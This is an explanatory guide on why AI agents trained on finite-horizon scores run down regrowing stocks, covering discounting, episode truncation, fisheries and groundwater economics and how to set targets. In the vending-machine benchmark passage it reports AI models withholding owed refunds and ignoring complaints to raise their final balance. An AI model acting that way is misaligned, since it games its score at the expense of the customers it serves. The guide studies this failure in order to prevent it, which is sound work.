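# How to train and test AI agents so that they do not run down slowly depleting stocks

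## Why an agent's score can rise while a stock runs down

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly acts in an environment and observes the result. Its developers usually judge it by a score that adds up results over a fixed period, such as a season's crop or a year's profit, and they often train it on the same score. This works badly when the agent draws on a stock that outlasts the period. For example, an agent scored on a farm's income over five years can raise its score by exhausting the soil. If the poor harvests begin in year eight, the score doesn't include them.

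### Stocks, flows and regrowth

Soil fertility is a stock, a quantity that persists over time, that use draws down and that may regrow. A flow is the amount that people or natural processes take from the stock or add to it per unit of time. In an aquifer, the stock is the underground water, pumping is a flow out and seeping rain is a flow in. The water level falls whenever pumping exceeds seepage. The fall is usually slow. *Rapid groundwater decline and some cases of recovery in aquifers globally* covers 170,000 monitoring wells and 1,693 aquifer systems. Scimex's *Groundwater may be rapidly declining in aquifers globally* reports that water levels were falling by 0.1 metres a year in 36% of aquifers and by more than 0.5 metres a year in 12%. At 0.1 metres a year, the water falls half a metre in five years, which a farmer with a deep well may not notice.

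How fast a stock regrows often depends on how much of it is left. Fertile soil grows more plants, whose roots and stalks rot and feed the soil, so a field that has lost most of its organic matter recovers more slowly. Customer goodwill, the readiness of customers to come back, changes less regularly. It rises with good service and falls with bad, but the accounts show no loss until people stop buying.

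Some stocks recover only when someone pays to restore them. In England and Wales, the regulator Ofwat sets each water company's funding for five years at a time. In the first four years of the 2020–25 period, the companies replaced 0.14% of their water mains a year. At that pace, according to the National Audit Office's *Regulating for investment and outcomes in the water sector* (2025), renewing the whole network would take 700 years, compared with 125 years at the average pace since privatisation. The companies overspent their operating budgets in the same four years.

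### How results become a score

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to collect more of it. An episode is one bounded run of the agent in its environment, after which the environment usually goes back to its starting state. For the farming agent an episode might be one five-year lease. The return is the total reward, usually with less weight on later rewards. In the definition that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, it is

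G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward and γ (gamma), the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With yearly steps and γ = 0.9, a crop that comes five years after the next one counts at 0.9⁵, or 59%, of its full value.

The evaluation horizon is the length of time over which results count towards the agent's score, and it need not match the length of the training episodes. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for one year. The score is the money balance on the last day, regardless of how customers feel about the business by then. Customers sometimes demand refunds. A refund reduces the balance at once, while a refusal reduces goodwill, part of which would matter only after the test ends. Inc. reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 withheld a $3.50 refund after weighing the risk of bad reviews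 against the time a refund takes, and that the model later listed "Refund Avoidance" among the strategies that had worked. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, the later Claude Opus 5 reached a record mean balance of $11,182 while ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

### A worked example

Take a stock, say of fish, that regrows each year by

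F(x) = r x (1 − x/K)

where x is the present stock, K = 100 is the most the water can hold, and r = 0.05 is the yearly growth rate when the stock is small. Regrowth is low when there are few fish to breed and low again when the water is nearly full. It peaks halfway, at x = 50, where F(50) = 0.05 × 50 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. That is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest the stock can supply indefinitely. Let the stock start at 50, let each unit sell for 1, and let fishing cost nothing. The score is the undiscounted income over five years.

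| What the agent does | Five-year score | Stock left | Yearly harvest that the remaining stock can sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 1.25 a year | 5 × 1.25 = 6.25 | 50 | 1.25 |
| Takes 2 a year | 5 × 2 = 10 | 46.2 | 1.24 |
| Sells everything on the first day | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes 1.25 a year, then sells everything at the end | 6.25 + 50 = 56.25 | 0 | 0 |

No policy can score above 56.25. The score is the agent's total harvest, which equals the starting stock plus all regrowth minus what is left at the end. The starting stock is 50, regrowth over five years cannot exceed 6.25, and what is left cannot fall below zero. Each unit still in the water on the last day therefore lowers the score by one point. The agent that empties the stock scores nine times as much as the one that sustains it, and the sustaining agent would need 45 years of steady harvests to match that score. The emptied stock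 never recovers, because a stock of zero has no regrowth (F(0) = 0).

Real fish get harder to catch as their numbers fall, and a sudden glut lowers the price, so a real sell-off would bring in less than the 50 in the example. It would still raise the score as long as one more fish sells for more than it costs to catch.

### Four causes of depletion

An agent can empty a stock for any of four reasons, and the cure for one often does nothing for another.

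Sometimes the scoring stops too early, as in the fishing example. The same problem arises wherever someone optimises over a finite period. *Dynamic Energy Management* (2019) notes that a cost-minimising plan for a power system with batteries will, except in unusual cases, end with the batteries empty, because any charge left over could have replaced some paid generation. *Optimising for the long game* (Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews models that plan national energy systems over decades and calls the same distortion "end effects". The model's choices become more short-sighted as it nears the end of its horizon, where it tends to favour gas turbines, which are cheap to build but expensive to run, over wind and solar.

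The remedy is to credit the agent for the stock it leaves behind, or to run the episode well past the period of interest. *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026) uses episodes of 1,024 steps, or 40 seasonal cycles, to give agents a chance to learn strategies that bring benefits over several seasons. But a longer episode alone only delays the point at which the agent sells off the stock. Over ten years, the best fishing policy scores 12.5 + 50 = 62.5 and still leaves no fish.

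Heavy discounting can lead an agent to empty a stock even when scoring never stops. Holding the stock at 50 brings in 1.25 a year for ever, which has a present value of 1.25/δ, where δ (delta) is the discount rate per year. At δ = 2.5%, that equals 50, the price of the whole stock today. At any higher rate, selling everything at once beats holding the stock at 50 for ever, although an intermediate stock level may beat both. Designers can exceed this threshold without noticing, because they set the discount factor γ per step while the stock regrows per year. The conversion is δ = −ln(γ)/dt, where dt is the length of a step in years. With monthly steps, even a γ of 0.99 means a discount rate of about 12% a year, which lowers the present value of the income to 10.4.

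The remedy here is to choose the yearly discount rate first and calculate γ from it. Some designers drop discounting when a task has a known end. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that this avoids a systematic bias towards early rewards. But the fishing score has no discounting either, and it still rewards the sell-off. Reducing one problem can even worsen the other. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues observe that a higher discount rate weakens end effects, because what happens near the end then matters less to early decisions. However, it also makes the distant future matter less: at 10% a year, a cost of €1,000 forty years away counts as €22.

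In other cases nobody can see the stock. The agent in the table that takes 2 units a year lands the same catch every year, and after five years the stock has fallen only from 50 to 46.2. If the agent carries on, the stock will run out after about 47 years, but an agent that observes only its catch has no warning until very late. Barfuss and Mann (2022), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, trained a simulated learner to harvest a stock with the same type of growth curve, and made its view less exact by merging neighbouring stock levels into one reading. Most of the merged views led to lower rewards than an exact view, and the coarsest did clearly worse. A few moderately detailed views raised the reward by about 1%, apparently because they made the learner act as if it gave future rewards more weight than its discount factor implied. This small gain is peculiar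 to small environments with six to nine stock levels, so it is a poor reason to leave a stock unmeasured.

The remedy is to measure or estimate the stock and include the result in the agent's observations. Developers need the figure too, because they cannot credit an agent for leaving stock behind if they cannot assess how much is left.

Finally, several users may share the stock. Suppose a fish left in the water would add three fish to later catches. A sole owner leaves it there. With five users who share later catches equally, whoever takes the fish gains one and loses only a fifth of three, or 0.6. Each user therefore takes it, and together they lose three later fish for every one they take. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put learning agents into a game in which apples regrow faster when more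 apples remain nearby. A lone agent learned to harvest sustainably. Agents in a group learned to strip the map. At the worst point of training, the apples were gone about halfway through each episode, and the agents collected less than half as many as when they had moved at random. The lone agent played on a smaller map, so the comparison is not clean, but the difference is in the direction economic theory predicts.

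Better foresight does not help here, since one user's restraint mostly leaves more for the others. The remedy has to change what each user gains by taking more, for example through a cap on the total harvest, exclusive rights to part of the stock, or a charge for the loss each user causes the others.

A developer can often tell the causes apart by changing one thing and retraining. If a longer episode moves the sell-off to the new end date, the scoring stopped too early. If the agent draws the stock down from the first day however long the episode is, it probably discounts future rewards too heavily. If the depletion stops once the agent can read the stock level, the cause was the missing reading, and if it stops once the agent has the stock to itself, the cause was sharing. Real cases mix these causes, as with the water companies in England and Wales. They work to five-year budgets, but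 the National Audit Office also found that their regulators have no shared understanding of the condition of the pipes, so a longer budget period alone might change little.

### What a reset hides

Most training environments reset after every episode. In the apple game of Perolat and colleagues, once the agents strip a patch, it stays bare until the episode ends, and then the whole map is full again.

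A training algorithm learns what a situation is worth from the rewards that follow it. In the fishing example, the sell-off comes at the very end of the episode, so no rewards follow it. The next entry in the training data is a new episode with 50 units in the water. Because the agent never spends a year fishing in an empty sea, the algorithm has no data from which to learn that such years are bad. The real fishery would continue past the cut-off, and stopping a process that would have continued is called truncation.

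Over 1,000 training episodes, or 5,000 simulated years, the sell-off policy harvests 1,000 × 56.25 = 56,250 units. A single stock without resets could have supplied at most 50 + 5,000 × 1.25 = 6,300 units in that time. The other 49,950 units came from the 999 resets, each of which put 50 fish back into the water.

Testing the trained agent on fresh episodes does not expose the problem, because each of them also begins with a full 50 units and ends at the sale. Fresh episodes are the usual check that an agent has not merely memorised its training runs. The agent scores 56.25 again, so it appears to be a good one.

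### Depletion without ill intent, and without error

An agent can run down a stock without wanting to do damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model an agent whose score counts only some of the things its user cares about, in a world where resources can move from one of these things to another. They prove that if the optimisation converges, every unscored quantity ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could improve its score by lowering that quantity slightly and using the freed resources to raise a scored one.

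Their example is a system that recommends content, with four things of value: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose that each starts at 5, that none can fall below 0, and that the score counts only the first two. The agent gets its highest score by raising those two to about 7.1 each and cutting the others to 0. Its score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total value to the user falls from 20 to 14.1.

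Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that such an outcome "may not even be suboptimal", and the same is true of an empty stock. If nobody will need the fish after year five, leaving them in the water is wasteful. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran groups of language-model agents for 120 rounds in GovSim, a simulation in which the agents share a resource that regrows. In its fishing scenario, agents that used their reasoning method kept the pool at full capacity until the last rounds and then emptied it. This was the best possible play, because the agents knew when the game would end and leftover fish had no value. In the pasture scenario, half of the runs with the same method had collapsed by round 12, typically because the agents divided up the whole pool in a single round instead of the half they could safely take. This was a mistake, because more than a hundred rounds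 of harvests remained.

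## When using up a stock is the best choice

The GovSim runs showed that agents can empty a stock through good play or by mistake, so an empty stock alone isn't evidence that an agent did badly. A developer first needs a target for how much of the stock the agent should leave, and by when. Economists have studied this question for almost a century, mostly for fish and minerals. They often find that the best amount to leave is less than the present stock, and sometimes zero.

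### The rule for a sole owner

Suppose one person owns the fish stock from the worked example, catches fish at no cost and can sell any number at a price of 1. Money invested elsewhere earns δ a year. If the owner sells the stock down from 50 to some level x, invests the proceeds and from then on harvests exactly the regrowth, the yearly income is

δ(50 − x) + F(x)

Selling one more fish adds δ to the first term and takes F′(x) from the second, where F′(x) is the extra yearly regrowth that one more unit of stock brings. The owner gains by selling as long as δ is the larger of the two, and should stop where

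F′(x) = δ

The growth curve in the example is called logistic. Its slope is F′(x) = r(1 − 2x/K), so the target is

x* = (K/2)(1 − δ/r)

At a discount rate of 2%, the target stock is x* = 50 × (1 − 0.02/0.05) = 30. The owner sells 20 fish, earns 0.40 a year on the proceeds and harvests 1.05 a year, for a total of 1.45. Keeping all 50 fish would bring in 1.25 a year, and selling all of them 1.00. At a discount rate of 5%, the target is zero. The owner then sells everything and earns 2.50 a year, twice the maximum sustainable yield, and keeping some of the fish would not earn more. Selling everything is also the best choice at any higher rate.

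With no discounting, the formula gives 50, the stock level that produces the maximum sustainable yield. That yield has long been an official goal of fisheries management, but taking it as a fixed catch leaves no margin for a bad year. Suppose a fleet takes 1.25 units every year and one bad winter leaves 45 units instead of 50. Regrowth is then only 1.24, so the stock keeps shrinking, very slowly at first, until it is gone. A fleet that harvests only what exceeds 50 units avoids this. That is a good reason to set the target as a stock level rather than a catch.

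Clark, Clarke and Munro (1979) explain in *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks* that the best route to the target is the fastest one. The owner harvests at full capacity when the stock is above the target and not at all when it is below. In the example fishery, an owner with a stock of 20 units and a target of 30 would have to stop fishing for almost 11 years. This policy assumes that the price stays the same however much the owner sells, and that the owner can resell the boats for what they cost. If the boats have no resale value, their purchase price stops mattering once the owner has bought them, and Clark and colleagues find that it is more profitable to fish the stock down further.

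Judged by a 2% rate, the agent that took 2 units a year did nothing wrong in its first five years, because it would need about 25 years to reach 30. The problem is that it would keep taking units past 30.

The same comparison works for stocks that recover only when someone pays. Suppose a water company saves £6 a year in leaks and repairs for every £100 it spends on new mains, and the saving shrinks by 1% a year as the pipes age. The net return is 5%, so the company should replace the pipes if its discount rate is 4% and let them decay if it is 6%.

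### When harvest costs protect the stock

Harvest costs that rise as the stock thins change the target. Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, set out the general rule. With a price p and a cost c(x) of catching one unit when the stock is x, it is

F′(x) − c′(x)F(x) / (p − c(x)) = δ

The new term is the marginal stock effect. Because c(x) falls as the stock grows, c′(x) is negative and the term is positive. Leaving a fish in the water therefore brings a second return, because it makes all later fish cheaper to catch.

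Suppose that catching one unit in the example costs 10/x, where x is the stock. A unit then costs 0.20 to catch when the stock is 50 and 1.00, the full selling price, when the stock is 10.

| Discount rate | Target without harvest costs | Target with a cost of 10/x |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 55 |
| 1% | 40 | 47 |
| 2% | 30 | 40 |
| 4% | 10 | 29 |
| 5% | 0 | 25 |
| 10% | 0 | 16 |

With these costs, no discount rate can push the target below 10, because below that level each fish costs more to catch than it sells for. Costs rule out deliberate extinction whenever the last fish would sell at a loss, but may only delay it if the last fish would still sell at a profit.

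The mathematician Colin Clark argued in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973), and in a companion article in *Science*, that a rational owner could drive a stock to the brink of extinction. This went against the prevailing view. In 1962 the economists Crutchfield and Zellner had concluded that a private sole owner would never take a stock below the level of maximum sustainable yield, however high the discount rate. For Clark's result to hold, the last fish must be worth catching and the discount rate must exceed the growth rate r. Munro and Sumaila add that Clark's own condition was stricter, a discount rate above 2r, or 10% in the example. This allows for the marginal stock effect, which can itself be worth up to r when costs rise ever more steeply as the stock shrinks. Exclusive rights prevent depletion that comes from sharing, but they do not protect a stock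 that grows more slowly than invested money would.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens in real fisheries. Grafton and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2007, using data from actual fisheries, that the most profitable stock is larger than the one that gives the maximum sustainable yield, and that even high discount rates pose no threat of extinction. Much of the later debate concerned the catch equation h = qE^α x^β, where h is the catch, E is fishing effort, x is the abundance of fish and q is a constant. The exponent β measures how strongly the catch depends on abundance. It is low for fish that swim in dense schools, because boats can still find the last school. Clark replied that extinction is never the best choice if α + β is above 1, but that if the sum is 1 or less, extinction is the best choice under some combination of prices, costs and discount rates. According to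 Munro and Sumaila, Grafton and colleagues estimated the sum at exactly 1 for one of their own fisheries.

Many of the stocks that software agents draw on do not become harder to use as they run down. For example, a vending-machine agent can refuse a refund just as easily when customer goodwill is nearly gone as when it is plentiful.

Whether extinction is optimal can also depend on the starting stock. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser let the benefit per fish vary with the size of the harvest. At interest rates above the growth rate, extinction was then optimal only if the stock started small. Some populations also die out on their own below a minimum size. Cropper shows in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* that if the stock of such a population is small enough, harvesting it to extinction can be the most profitable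 plan at any discount rate. The formula for x* does not apply to such a stock.

Random growth complicates the calculation, but a simple policy can survive it. scikit-agent's *Resource Extraction Model*, part of a software library for simulating agents, offers a 1979 result by Reed as a benchmark for reinforcement learning. The policy is to harvest whatever exceeds a fixed level

S* = c₀(1 − γ) / (p(1 − γR))

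where c₀/x is the unit cost, γ the discount factor and R the average growth multiple per period. With c₀ = 10, p = 5, γ = 0.95 and R = 1.02, S* is 3.2, against a break-even stock of 2. If c₀ is zero, so is S*. Growth in this model never levels off, so harvest costs are all that keeps an impatient owner from selling everything.

### Open access

*The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) deals with fisheries that nobody owns. The idea came from Gordon's 1951 survey of the fisheries of Prince Edward Island in Canada, where landings had not risen for years even though the numbers of traps and fishers had grown substantially (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024, *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*). Gordon argued that newcomers look at the average catch per boat. If that covers the cost of fishing, they join, even though most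 of a new boat's catch comes out of the catches of others. Entry stops only when the average boat breaks even. By then the fishery yields no rent, the income left after all costs, including the fishers' own time.

In the example with harvest costs, boats keep arriving until the stock is down to 10. Together they then catch 0.45 a year and only cover their costs. A sole owner with a 2% discount rate would hold the stock at 40, catch 1.20 a year and make a profit of 0.90. But a sole owner who cares only about the current season would also fish the stock down to the break-even level of 10, so we can't tell from the level of a depleted stock whether sharing or discounting depleted it.

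### Stocks that do not regrow

Fossil groundwater, which seeped underground long ago when the climate was wetter, has negligible regrowth. F′(x) is then zero at every stock level, so F′(x) = δ has no solution for any positive discount rate δ. Any use depletes the stock, so the target has to be a path for the stock over time.

Harold Hotelling derived that path in 1931. The price minus the cost of extraction must rise at the discount rate. If it rose more slowly, owners would do better to sell now and invest the money; if it rose faster, they would all hold back. For example, a stock might hold 50 units of water that cost nothing to extract, with a discount rate of 2% and buyers who spend the same total every year whatever the price. The price then rises by 2% a year, so sales fall by 2% a year. For the stock to last, first-year sales must be about 2% of it, or 1 unit. An agent on this path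 has 45.2 units left after five years, so a developer can fault an agent that has much less or much more.

The rising price gives the agent a reason to keep some of the stock for later. In a simulator where the price never changes, an agent that discounts at all does best by selling everything at once, and the training algorithm will tend to find that policy.

### Soil and groundwater

A farmer who owns the land bears the loss when soil washes away. From this, McConnell (1983) concluded in *An Economic Model of Soil Conservation* that under most institutional arrangements the private rate of erosion equals the socially best rate, and that governments should act only where erosion causes significant pollution. The farmer in the model maximises profits over a planning period plus the farm's market value at the end. Some erosion is therefore optimal, just as selling fish down to 30 is.

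The result depends on that final market value. Saliba, in *Soil Productivity and Farmers' Erosion Control Incentives*, built a fuller model and showed that in the last year an extra centimetre of soil is worth to the farmer exactly what it adds to the price of the land. If buyers cannot tell deep soil from shallow, it adds nothing. A tenant who hands back the farm after five years also gains nothing from the soil left at the end, and an agent whose score stops then gains nothing from the stock it leaves. Saliba also objected that McConnell's farmers choose a rate of soil loss directly, whereas real farmers choose crops and tillage, and the slope of the land determines how much soil is lost as a result. The right target for soil loss varies from field to field. On deep, fertile soil, losing a little depth may hardly affect yields. Saliba cites work by Walker in which farmers profited from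 switching to soil-saving tillage at once on shallow, eroded land but did better to wait on deep soils.

Gisser and Sánchez found in 1980 that the best possible control of groundwater pumping gained little over letting farmers pump freely, even though farmers over the same aquifer share its water. In a large aquifer, one farmer's pumping adds very little to the others' later costs, and as the water table falls, the rising cost of lifting water makes everyone cut back. Utrecht University's *Optimal groundwater pumping strategies that include surface water* describes the finding as implying that groundwater management would be pointless.

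Later work has narrowed this finding. *Is the Gisser and Sanchez model too simple* attributes it partly to assuming that pumping costs rise linearly as the water level falls, and partly to leaving out the benefits of water that stays in the ground. Bierkens, van Beek and Wanders (2024), in *Gisser-Sánchez revisited*, added the exchange of water between aquifers and rivers to the model and mapped the results worldwide. They found the effect almost everywhere, but only when they ignored environmental damage such as shrinking streams. When they included that damage, the best plan left notably more water in the ground in many of the main areas of depletion and raised total welfare.

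Managing groundwater need not cost farmers much, even where it gains them little. Huang, Janovsky and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Agent System for Groundwater Depletion Using Game Theory*, simulated five neighbouring irrigators over the Ogallala aquifer in Kansas, where natural recharge replaces about 15% of what people pump. When each irrigator maximised its own profit, together they ran the water down. Under legally binding local limits, their combined profit rose slightly. A developer who scores an irrigation agent on profit alone may therefore see almost no difference between a policy that saves the aquifer and one that drains it. The two policies differ mostly in the value of the water to people and rivers that the score does not count.

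### Which discount rate for a public stock

Without harvest costs, raising the discount rate from 2% to 5% lowers the target stock from 30 to zero. A private owner's discount rate is the return that money earns elsewhere, but choosing the rate for a public fishery or aquifer also means deciding how much to leave to people who have no say.

Those who favour the market return can argue that if investments earn 5%, selling the fish leaves later generations better off, with 2.50 a year instead of 1.25. The argument fails if the present generation spends the money rather than investing it, or if money cannot replace what the stock supplied.

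Others build the rate up from ethical and economic assumptions. A common formula is

δ = ρ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, η measures how much less an extra unit of consumption is worth to richer people, and ρ is a discount on welfare only because it comes later. With g = 2% and η = 1, setting ρ to zero gives a discount rate of 2% and a target of 30, while raising ρ to 3% gives a rate of 5%, at which the best choice is to empty the sea.

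The sharpest disagreement is over ρ. Those who favor zero argue that people's welfare should not count for less because they are born later. Those who favor a higher value reply that people are impatient in their own lives, and that a ρ of zero can require heavy sacrifices from a present generation that is poorer than later ones. A small ρ is easier to defend as an allowance for the chance that nobody will be there to use the stock. The growth term is also disputed. People may become richer overall while clean groundwater becomes scarcer, and a rate based on average consumption then undervalues the water.

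Munro and Sumaila think it reasonable to assume that the social discount rate is lower than the private one. They also point to existence value, the value people place on a species simply existing, which private owners have little reason to count. If the public places even a small value on each fish in the water, such as 0.01 a year, the target at a 5% discount rate rises from 0 to 10.

Chichilnisky (1997), in *What Is Sustainable Development?*, objects to discounting at a constant rate, whatever that rate is. Experiments suggest that people do not discount this way, but distinguish less between two successive years the further off those years are. The deeper objection is that discounting makes the present a dictator, in the sense that whenever one plan beats another under a discounted sum, nothing that happens after some finite date could reverse the ranking. Ranking plans by their long-run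 average has the opposite fault, since no finite number of generations can affect that average.

### Floors that hold at any rate

Chichilnisky proposes to rule out both kinds of dictatorship. In its simplest form, the resulting criterion is a weighted sum of the discounted total and the level of welfare that a plan approaches in the very long run. An empty stock yields nothing in the long run, so the criterion counts heavily against extinction. It is much less useful for choosing what level to keep the stock at. Suppose the discounted part is highest with a stock of 30 and the long-run part is highest with a stock of 50. The manager can hold the stock at 30 for now and plan to rebuild it later. Delaying the rebuilding by another year always raises the discounted part and leaves the long-run part unchanged, so with a constant discount rate no best plan exists. A training run of finite length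 also never reaches the long run. A later paper, *Avoiding extinction* (Chichilnisky, 2009), shows that the criterion is equivalent to ordinary discounting with a constraint that guarantees long-run survival, which is easier to apply.

The economist Ciriacy-Wantrup had reached a similar position by a more practical route, with his safe minimum standard. *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, by Bishop and Scott, explains that the standard keeps a stock out of the "critical zone" where further losses risk becoming irreversible. Its supporters assume that irreversible losses could be very large, that nobody knows the probabilities well enough to calculate an expected value, and that fairness to later generations counts. Bishop (1978), in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, would give up the standard if the social costs were unacceptably large, and Bishop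 and Scott describe it as a "soft constraint" that reveals the cost of protecting the future.

In the worked example, with a 5% discount rate and no harvest costs, selling everything is worth 50. Keeping 30 units forever yields 20 from the initial sale and 1.05/0.05 = 21 from later harvests. The total is 41, so a floor of 30 costs 9. A floor of 10 costs only 1. The cost in this example grows with the square of the floor, so a low floor provides insurance at little cost.

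Mainstream economists reply that a careful cost-benefit analysis can include the value of keeping options open, so a separate standard is unnecessary. Bishop had used game theory to defend the standard as the choice that minimises the worst possible loss, but Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered Species and the Safe Minimum Standard*, found two equally plausible versions of the game, one that favours preservation and one that favours extinction. The case for the standard therefore rests on irreversibility and fairness, which are both matters of judgement.

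Supporters of strong sustainability hold that money and machines cannot replace certain natural stocks, so each generation must pass these on intact, however much they would sell for. This rule suits an aquifer that is a town's only water supply better than it suits a fish stock with close substitutes. It is hard to decide which stocks qualify.

### Choosing a target and recording the choice

A developer can set a target in six steps.

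1. Name the stock, its unit and everyone whose gains and losses count. For an aquifer, decide here whether rivers and later users are among them.
2. Estimate the growth curve, the cost of harvesting at low stock levels and any minimum size below which the stock cannot recover. If it does not regrow, plan a path of use in place of a fixed level.
3. Choose a yearly discount rate before anyone sets the agent's discount factor. A private owner can use the return on other investments. For a public stock, the choice belongs to whoever is accountable for it, such as a ministry or a water authority.
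4. Calculate the target at that rate, and again at a lower and a higher one. With harvest costs, the example gives 47 at 1%, 40 at 2% and 25 at 5%. If the target swings widely, the rate needs more scrutiny than the growth data.
5. Choose a floor above the danger zone, work out what it costs, and ask the accountable person whether that cost is acceptable. Where the floor is higher than the calculated target, use the floor. The developer can then decide how to enforce it in training.
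6. Write down the target, the floor, the rate, who chose each of them, on what date and for what reason, and when they will review the choice. An entry might read: "Target 40, at a 2% rate set by the fisheries ministry. Floor 20, set by the ministry's biologists. At 5% the target would be 25. Review after the next stock survey." If the only entry under "rate" is the default discount factor of a software library, nobody has chosen a target yet.

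## Setting the episode length and the discount factor

Once the accountable person has chosen a yearly discount rate, the developer has to use it to set the discount factor per step and the episode length in the training software. If the discount factor is even slightly lower than that rate implies, emptying a slow stock becomes the best policy. If the episode ends too early, or the software handles its ending incorrectly, the agent never learns how much harm an empty stock causes.

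### The agent's horizon and the speed of the stock

To an agent with discount factor γ, a reward of 1 at every step for ever is worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

With a discount factor of γ, a constant reward received at every step forever has the same total value as 1/(1 − γ) steps of that reward without discounting. Researchers call this number of steps the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps. About 37% of the discounted total comes from rewards beyond the horizon, so it is not a sharp limit.

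The stock has a time scale too. In the worked example it grows by at most 5% a year, which gives 1/0.05 = 20 years. Let H be the agent's effective horizon in years. Since H is close to 1/δ, the target stock without harvest costs becomes

x* = 50 × (1 − 20/H)

An agent with a horizon of 50 years should keep 30 fish, and one with a horizon of 25 years should keep 10. At 20 years or less, the best choice is to keep none. With monthly steps, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of only 8.3 years.

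To set γ, start from the yearly rate and invert the conversion δ = −ln(γ)/dt:

γ = e^(−δ·dt)

As before, dt is the length of a step in years. The table shows what the common setting of γ = 0.99 implies for different step lengths, and which γ gives a rate of 2%.

| Step | Yearly rate implied by γ = 0.99 | Target stock at that rate | γ for 2% a year | Effective horizon at 2%, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
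| Year | 1.0% | 40 | 0.9802 | about 50 |
| Month | 12% | 0 | 0.9983 | about 600 |
| Week | 52% | 0 | 0.99962 | about 2,600 |
| Day | 367% | 0 | 0.999945 | about 18,250 |

If a developer switches from monthly to weekly steps for finer control but leaves γ unchanged, the annual discount rate rises from 12% to 52%. Rounding γ also matters. With monthly steps, γ = 0.998 gives a target of 26 fish, while γ = 0.999 gives 38. Any monthly γ below about 0.9958 means an annual discount rate above 5%, which reduces the target to zero.

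### What a fixed end does to the plan

Even with the right discount factor, an agent whose score stops after five years will sell 20 fish on the first day, hold the stock at 30 and sell the rest on the last day.

Ermon, Conrad and colleagues (2012), in *Playing games against nature*, found this effect in a model of the Pacific halibut fishery in one management area off Alaska. They fitted the model to data from 1975 to 2007 and calculated the best harvests over 33 years at a 5% discount rate, assuming the worst plausible growth every year. Because each season with any fishing had a fixed cost of $5 million, the best plan was to fish in pulses. In the first year, the fleet should fish only if the stock exceeded about 177 million pounds, and then reduce it to 133 million. In the last year, the best plan was a very large harvest. Ermon and colleagues call this large harvest an artefact of the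 finite horizon, since the fleet in the model had no reason to leave any fish that it could catch at a profit.

Their remedy was a rolling horizon, in which the manager makes a new 33-year plan each year but carries out only its first year, and so never reaches a plan's final year. Over the 33 years, this brought in $874 million in discounted revenue, compared with $905 million for the plan with the final sell-off and $707 million for the harvest rates the fishery had actually used. The shortfall against the sell-off plan is expected, because that plan was chosen to maximize revenue over exactly those 33 years.

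Discounting weakened the end effect here, as it does in energy models, and the last harvest made up less than 8% of total revenue. However, discounting did not protect the fish left in the water.

### How far ahead is far enough

Ermon and colleagues used 33 years because their data covered that long. A better method comes from research on batteries and other energy stores. Their operators face the same problem on a scale of days, since they must decide how much charge to keep for later without knowing prices beyond the forecast.

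In *How long is long enough?*, Prat, Lusby and colleagues (2024) consider an operator who commits to the next 24 hours but plans further ahead. They call the plan's length a forecast horizon if nothing that happens after it could change the best decision for the first day. To test a given length, the operator solves the planning problem twice, once forcing the store to end at the lowest level it can reach and once at the highest. If both solutions leave the same charge at the end of the first day, the plan is long enough. If no pair of best solutions agrees, it is too short. The test works because, for any final level, some best path runs between the two extreme solutions, so it must pass through the point where they meet.

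The theorem covers stores that are too small to affect the price, but the same idea is easy to try on the fishery. Suppose the discount rate is 2% and the right final stock is unknown but between 0 and 50. If the plan must end with no fish, the owner sells 20 on the first day. If it must end with 50, the owner can still sell 20 on the first day as long as the plan lasts at least 17 years, which is how long the stock takes to grow back from 30 to 50 without fishing. The first decision is then the same in both cases. With a five-year plan, the owner who must end with 50 can sell only about 6 fish at the start, so the first decision depends on a guess about the right final stock.

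Prat and colleagues ran their test on Danish electricity prices from late 2024. Operators often plan 48 hours ahead, which was frequently too short for a store that fills in 12 hours and always too short for one that takes 56. For a slow store that also leaks, planning two days ahead lost 49% of the attainable profit, compared with 0.2% for five days. The required planning period depended heavily on the order of the prices. For one day in January, it ranged from 36 to 91 hours when the same later prices were rearranged, so a fixed rule of thumb is unreliable.

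Sometimes no episode length is long enough. If a store loses energy when charging and all later prices stay slightly below today's, the two solutions never agree on whether to sell now. For such cases, Prat and colleagues give an upper limit on the loss from stopping too soon, but it is very loose. In one case the limit was 2,400%, while the actual loss was zero.

### Truncation and termination

Unlike a planner, which can make a new plan every year, a trained agent has its plans built into its value estimates. What it learns about the end of an episode therefore depends on how the software handles the last step.

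Many training algorithms keep an estimate v̂(s) of the discounted reward still to come from each state s. After every step they move the estimate for the old state towards a target. For an ordinary step with reward r and new state s′, the target is

y = r + γ v̂(s′)

Using one estimate to correct another in this way is called bootstrapping. The target at the last step depends on why the episode stopped. If it stopped because the process really ended (termination), no reward can follow and the target is y = r. If it was cut off while the process would have gone on (truncation), the target should remain y = r + γ v̂(s′).

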